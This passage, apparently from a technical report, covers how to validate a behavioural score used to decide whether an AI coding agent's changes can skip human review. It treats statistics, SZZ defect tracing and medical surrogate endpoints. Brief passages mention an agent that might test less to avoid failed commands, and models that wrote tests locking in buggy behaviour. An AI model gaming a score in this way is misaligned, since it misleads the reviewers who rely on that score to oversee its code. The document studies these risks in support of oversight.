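For an AUC of 0.70, Q1 is 0.538 and Q2 is 0.576. With 210 sessions in each group:

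SE = √( [0.21 + 10.13 + 18.07] / 44,100 ) = 0.0254

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, or about ±0.05. If 10% of sessions are faulty, the team has to label about 2,100 sessions to find 210 faulty ones. The other 1,890 are correct, and using all of them narrows the interval to about ±0.04. If ±0.05 is precise enough, the team could stop at about 1,400 sessions. Halving the width of the interval takes about four times as many sessions.

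Showing that one score is better than another is harder. According to Hanley and McNeil's table, a study needs 652 correct and 652 faulty cases for each score to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between AUCs of 0.70 and 0.75. These numbers assume that each score is tested on separate cases. A study needs fewer cases if it applies both the session score and the baseline to the same sessions and compares them in pairs.

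The formula also assumes that the sessions are independent, which ten attempts at one task are not. If the task is easy, nearly all ten will succeed. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) gives the standard correction for averages, where m is the number of attempts per task and ρ is the intraclass correlation:

effective number = number of runs / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

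In Srinivasan and colleagues' data, ρ was between 0.71 and 0.82. The table uses 0.75.

| Tasks | Attempts per task | Runs | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,100 | 1 | 2,100 | 2,100 |
| 420 | 5 | 2,100 | 525 |
| 210 | 10 | 2,100 | 271 |

These figures are exact for an average, such as the fault rate, but only approximate for a pooled AUC. One task can never count for more than 1/ρ independent runs, or 1.33 here, however many attempts the team adds. The same limit applies to repeated ratings by an LLM judge. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten ratings of the same item were equivalent to only 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones.

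Adding tasks is therefore usually a better use of the budget than adding attempts per task. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) calculate that 100 tasks with four attempts each can give a standard error 68% lower than ten tasks with 40 attempts each. That example assumes that differences between tasks account for most of the variation. In their experiments with general assistant tasks, that share (ρ) ranged from 0.30 to 0.77, so a team should estimate it from a small pilot study.

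Within-task AUC requires repeated attempts at each task, and it can use only tasks with at least one success and one failure. If the agent succeeds with probability q, the chance of seeing both outcomes in r attempts is 1 − qʳ − (1 − q)ʳ. For a task that the agent solves 90% of the time, that chance is 18% with two attempts, 41% with five and 65% with ten.

With 200 tasks that each had four successes and one failure, a useless score would typically have a within-task AUC between 0.45 and 0.55. If 41% of tasks had both outcomes, the team would need about 490 tasks and 2,440 runs to get those 200. Real projects will probably need more, because many tasks nearly always succeed or nearly always fail. These replays would be in addition to the 1,400 to 2,100 ordinary sessions.

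### Tracing a defect to the session that caused it

During the follow-up, researchers have to work out which session introduced each defect. The usual method is SZZ, named after its three inventors' initials. It usually finds fixes by matching commits with bug reports, then traces each repaired line to the last commit that changed it before the fix. According to *Evaluating SZZ Implementations* (2023), the original version also discards most commits made after the bug report, since they came too late to have caused the bug.

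Suppose a user reports in March that the invoicing program leaves out afternoon invoices on the last day of the month. A programmer fixes this by changing "on or before the 31st" to "before the 1st of the next month". SZZ traces the old line to the commit from Session A, the quick wrong fix.

SZZ can go wrong in several ways. If someone had reformatted the line in February, SZZ would wrongly identify that change as the source of the bug. If the programmer had instead fixed the bug by adding a line that removes the time from each invoice, SZZ would have no old line to look up. *LLM-Based Agents for Identifying Bug-Introducing Commits* (2026) describes such additions as a typical case in which SZZ finds nothing. The fix may also be in a different file from the mistake. *Rethinking SZZ Search Strategies* (Kondo, Kondo and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of the Linux kernel in which this happened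 for more than 13% of the commits that introduced bugs.

Kondo and colleagues tested ten existing methods for finding the commit that introduced a bug, using 79 bug fixes in Java projects whose developers had named that commit. They also gave Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 5, the repository and the fix without telling it how to search.

| Method | Blamed commits that were guilty | Guilty commits found |
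|---|---|---|
| Basic SZZ | 28% | 66% |
| R-SZZ (blames only the most recent candidate) | 54% | 47% |
| Claude Code | 77% | 78% |

*Evaluating SZZ Implementations Through a Developer-informed Oracle* (2021) found that about 70% of the commits R-SZZ blamed had introduced the bug, but only when R-SZZ could use the date of the bug report. Basic SZZ blames the wrong commit nearly three times out of four, so it is a poor way to label sessions. Tracing a bug with Claude Code took about 50 seconds and cost $0.17, so a team could afford to use it on every fix and have a person check the result.

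Claude Code's answer differed from the developers' at least once on 22 of the 79 bugs. Claude Code was clearly wrong on only six of these. The developers had named the wrong commit on seven, and the other nine were ambiguous or incomplete. After the researchers corrected four labels and removed twelve doubtful cases, both of Claude Code's figures rose to 94%. The 94% applies only to bugs with one clear cause, and a team will also encounter bugs without one.

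In four of the ambiguous cases, one commit introduced a hidden fault and a later commit triggered it. Suppose the invoices had only dates when Session A ended, and another developer added times a month later. Session A's code would have been correct until then. The team has to decide in advance how to label such cases. Counting the session as correct seems fairer, because the code did what the user needed when the session ended.

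### Defects that nobody has found yet

SZZ can only trace a defect back from its fix, so a session without a known defect may still contain one. The median gap between change and repair was 88 days in the collection by Patel and colleagues, so a 90-day follow-up would have caught only about half of the defects.

Suppose the team had relied only on a 90-day follow-up, and it had revealed half of the 210 faulty sessions in the earlier example. The other 105 would be among the 1,995 sessions that looked correct. If they were similar to the faulty sessions the team found, a true AUC of 0.70 would be measured as 0.69, a small error. But the team would find only about 20 of the 40 faulty sessions with scores of at least 90, so it would report that 2% of the changes merged without review are faulty when the real figure is 4%.

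A longer follow-up helps, but the team can also estimate how many faulty sessions it has missed. It could give extra tests and a second review to 200 randomly chosen sessions that appeared correct. If ten proved faulty, there would be about 100 faulty sessions among all 1,995 that appeared correct. The sample would need enough high-scoring sessions to correct the fault rate for that group, since that rate matters when deciding whether to skip review.

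Defects surface sooner in code that many people use. A score that is lower for popular features would seem to predict defects even if the code in those features were no worse. The team should record how much each piece of code was used and track the code from every session for the same length of time.

### Surrogate endpoints in medicine

Medical researchers have a similar problem. A trial of a cancer drug may need many years to show whether patients live longer, so researchers look for a surrogate endpoint, an earlier measurement that can stand in for survival. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials*, proposed the strict criterion that a test of whether a treatment affects the surrogate must also be a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome.

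To stand in for an outcome, a surrogate must capture the treatment's whole effect on that outcome, according to *Informed decision‐making*, a review of statistical methods for surrogates. Here the surrogate is the session score and the treatment is the agent's instructions, so once we know a session's score, knowing which instructions the agent had should not help us predict whether its code is correct.

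A hypothetical example shows how a score can fail this test. Out of 1,000 sessions, half score high and half score low. The team then tells the agent to commit after every step, which moves 300 of the low-scoring sessions into the high group without changing their code.

| | High-scoring sessions | Share correct | Low-scoring sessions | Share correct | All correct sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
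| Before | 500 | 80% | 500 | 50% | 650 |
| After | 800 | 69% | 200 | 50% | 650 |

High-scoring sessions are more likely than low-scoring ones to produce correct code both before and after the change in instructions, so the score would pass an ordinary validation each time. But after the change, the average score is higher and the code is no better. The score fails Prentice's criterion because a high-scoring session has an 80% chance of correct code under the old instructions and a 69% chance under the new ones.

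*Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) discusses breast cancer patients who received drugs before surgery. At any given time, patients whose cancer had disappeared completely after the drugs had 0.44 times the other patients' rate of relapse, death or similar events. But across 12 randomized trials with 11,955 patients, a treatment's effect on how often the cancer disappeared completely explained only 3% of the variation in its effect on these later events (95% interval 0% to 25%).

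Buyse and colleagues explain that a patient with a less dangerous cancer tends to do well on both the surrogate measure and survival, whatever the treatment. The two can therefore be correlated across patients even if improving one does nothing for the other. Easy tasks can similarly make session scores correlate with correct code, since they tend to produce both clean logs and correct code. A treatment can also affect survival directly, for example through deadly side effects that the surrogate doesn't measure.

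In the worst case, improving the surrogate does harm. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* describes a drug that reduced irregular heartbeats, which doctors associated with deaths from heart disease. In later trials, patients who took the drug were more likely to die. Telling an agent to avoid failed commands could also do harm if the agent responds by testing less.

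Surrogates sometimes work. In a common type of early breast cancer, Buyse and colleagues found that treatment's effect on survival without relapse explained 85% of the variation in its effect on overall survival. They could show this only because they had data from eight randomized trials. Prentice's criteria are hard to apply, and *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* calls them conceptually important but of limited use in practice. Researchers now usually compare results from many trials instead.

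### A randomized test of raising the score

A team that wants to improve its code by raising the score needs the same kind of evidence. It picks a change that should raise the score, such as a rule that the agent must read a file before editing it, and randomly assigns each task to an agent with or without the rule. It then measures how often the code is correct in each group, using the same blind labels as before. If the score rises but correctness doesn't, the score is not a suitable target for that change.

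One experiment tests only one way of raising the score. A rule about reading files may improve both the score and the code, while a rule about frequent commits may improve only the score. The team should test several changes and check whether those that raise the score most also improve correctness most. If developers are likely to carry habits from one task to the next, the changes should be assigned to developers or teams instead of single tasks, which requires a larger study.

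Smaller improvements take more sessions to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the fault rate from 10% to 5%, the team needs about 430 independent sessions in each group. For a drop from 10% to 8%, it needs about 3,200 in each group.

Replaying a fixed set of tasks removes only some of this noise. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified from three models in two scaffolds. The share of tasks solved in a single pass through the benchmark varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, even when the setup stayed the same. According to *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), Bjarnason and colleagues calculated that it would take about nine passes to detect an improvement of two percentage points and about 36 to detect an improvement of one.

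### The precedent of test coverage

Software engineers have had a similar debate about test coverage, the share of a program's code that its tests run. Coverage is easy to compute, and code that no test runs is untested. But a test can run a line without checking that the result is right.

In 2014, Laura Inozemtseva and Reid Holmes examined 31,000 sets of tests for five Java systems. *Silent Success* (2026) summarises their study as finding only a low to moderate correlation between coverage and finding faults among sets of the same size. Larger sets cover more code and find more faults, so size explained much of the apparent value of coverage. They concluded that nobody should use coverage as a quality target.

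Other researchers disagreed or found complications. *Will My Tests Tell Me If I Break This Code?* (2016) describes earlier work in which coverage was a better guide to finding faults than the size of the test set. According to *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020), a later study found a strong link between finding faults and the number of assertions, the statements in a test that check a result. Another found that test sets assembled artificially for research gave stronger correlations than the original sets. Inozemtseva and Holmes used artificial sets, made by picking tests at random.

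*Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026) repeated the work with 101,123 tests that 11 language models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet, wrote for 318 Java methods with known bugs. When the models wrote tests from the correct version of the code, the models with the highest branch coverage (the share of the program's possible decisions that the tests exercise) also caught the most real bugs. The correlation was 0.86, based on only 13 model settings. Among sets of tests by the same model, the correlation between coverage and bugs caught was typically below 0.2. The number of tests made little difference, contrary to the 2014 result.

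When the models saw the faulty version, coverage was a weak guide in every comparison. In one example, a method wrongly reported that two identical texts were different because the program stored them in different formats. The model took this for the intended behaviour and wrote a test that required it. The test passed, and it added to coverage because it ran the faulty line.

A session score that ranks models correctly may do little to distinguish two sessions with the same model, so the study has to compare sessions that use the same model. The study also needs tests that the agent didn't write, because an agent's own tests are least informative when it has misunderstood the task.

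### When to validate again

A new model is the clearest reason to repeat the study, because its habits may differ and the link between behaviour and failure may weaken as models improve. In Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues' data, the within-task AUC after ten turns was 0.64 for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and 0.57 for one with 405 billion. A new scaffold or effort setting can matter too, since *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* found that both change how agents work. A new kind of task can also matter, because a threshold validated on small bug fixes may let through far more faulty code when the agent starts building whole features.

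Changes outside the agent can also make a validation out of date. The program that reads the logs may start counting errors differently, or reviewers may become less strict. If managers begin to reward high scores, the old results no longer apply to the way people use the tool. A surrogate measure in medicine weakened in a similar way. In one analysis of treatments for advanced bowel cancer, the effect on the time before the disease got worse explained 98% of the variation in the effect on survival. In a later analysis, after doctors had gained more drugs to use once the disease progressed, the figure was 46%.

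After each change, the team can label 100 new high-scoring sessions from different tasks instead of repeating the whole study. If 4% of high-scoring sessions were faulty in the original study, finding eight or more faulty sessions in the new sample would be a reason to stop skipping review and validate the score again. This rule would raise a false alarm about 5% of the time and detect a rise from 4% to 12% about 92% of the time.
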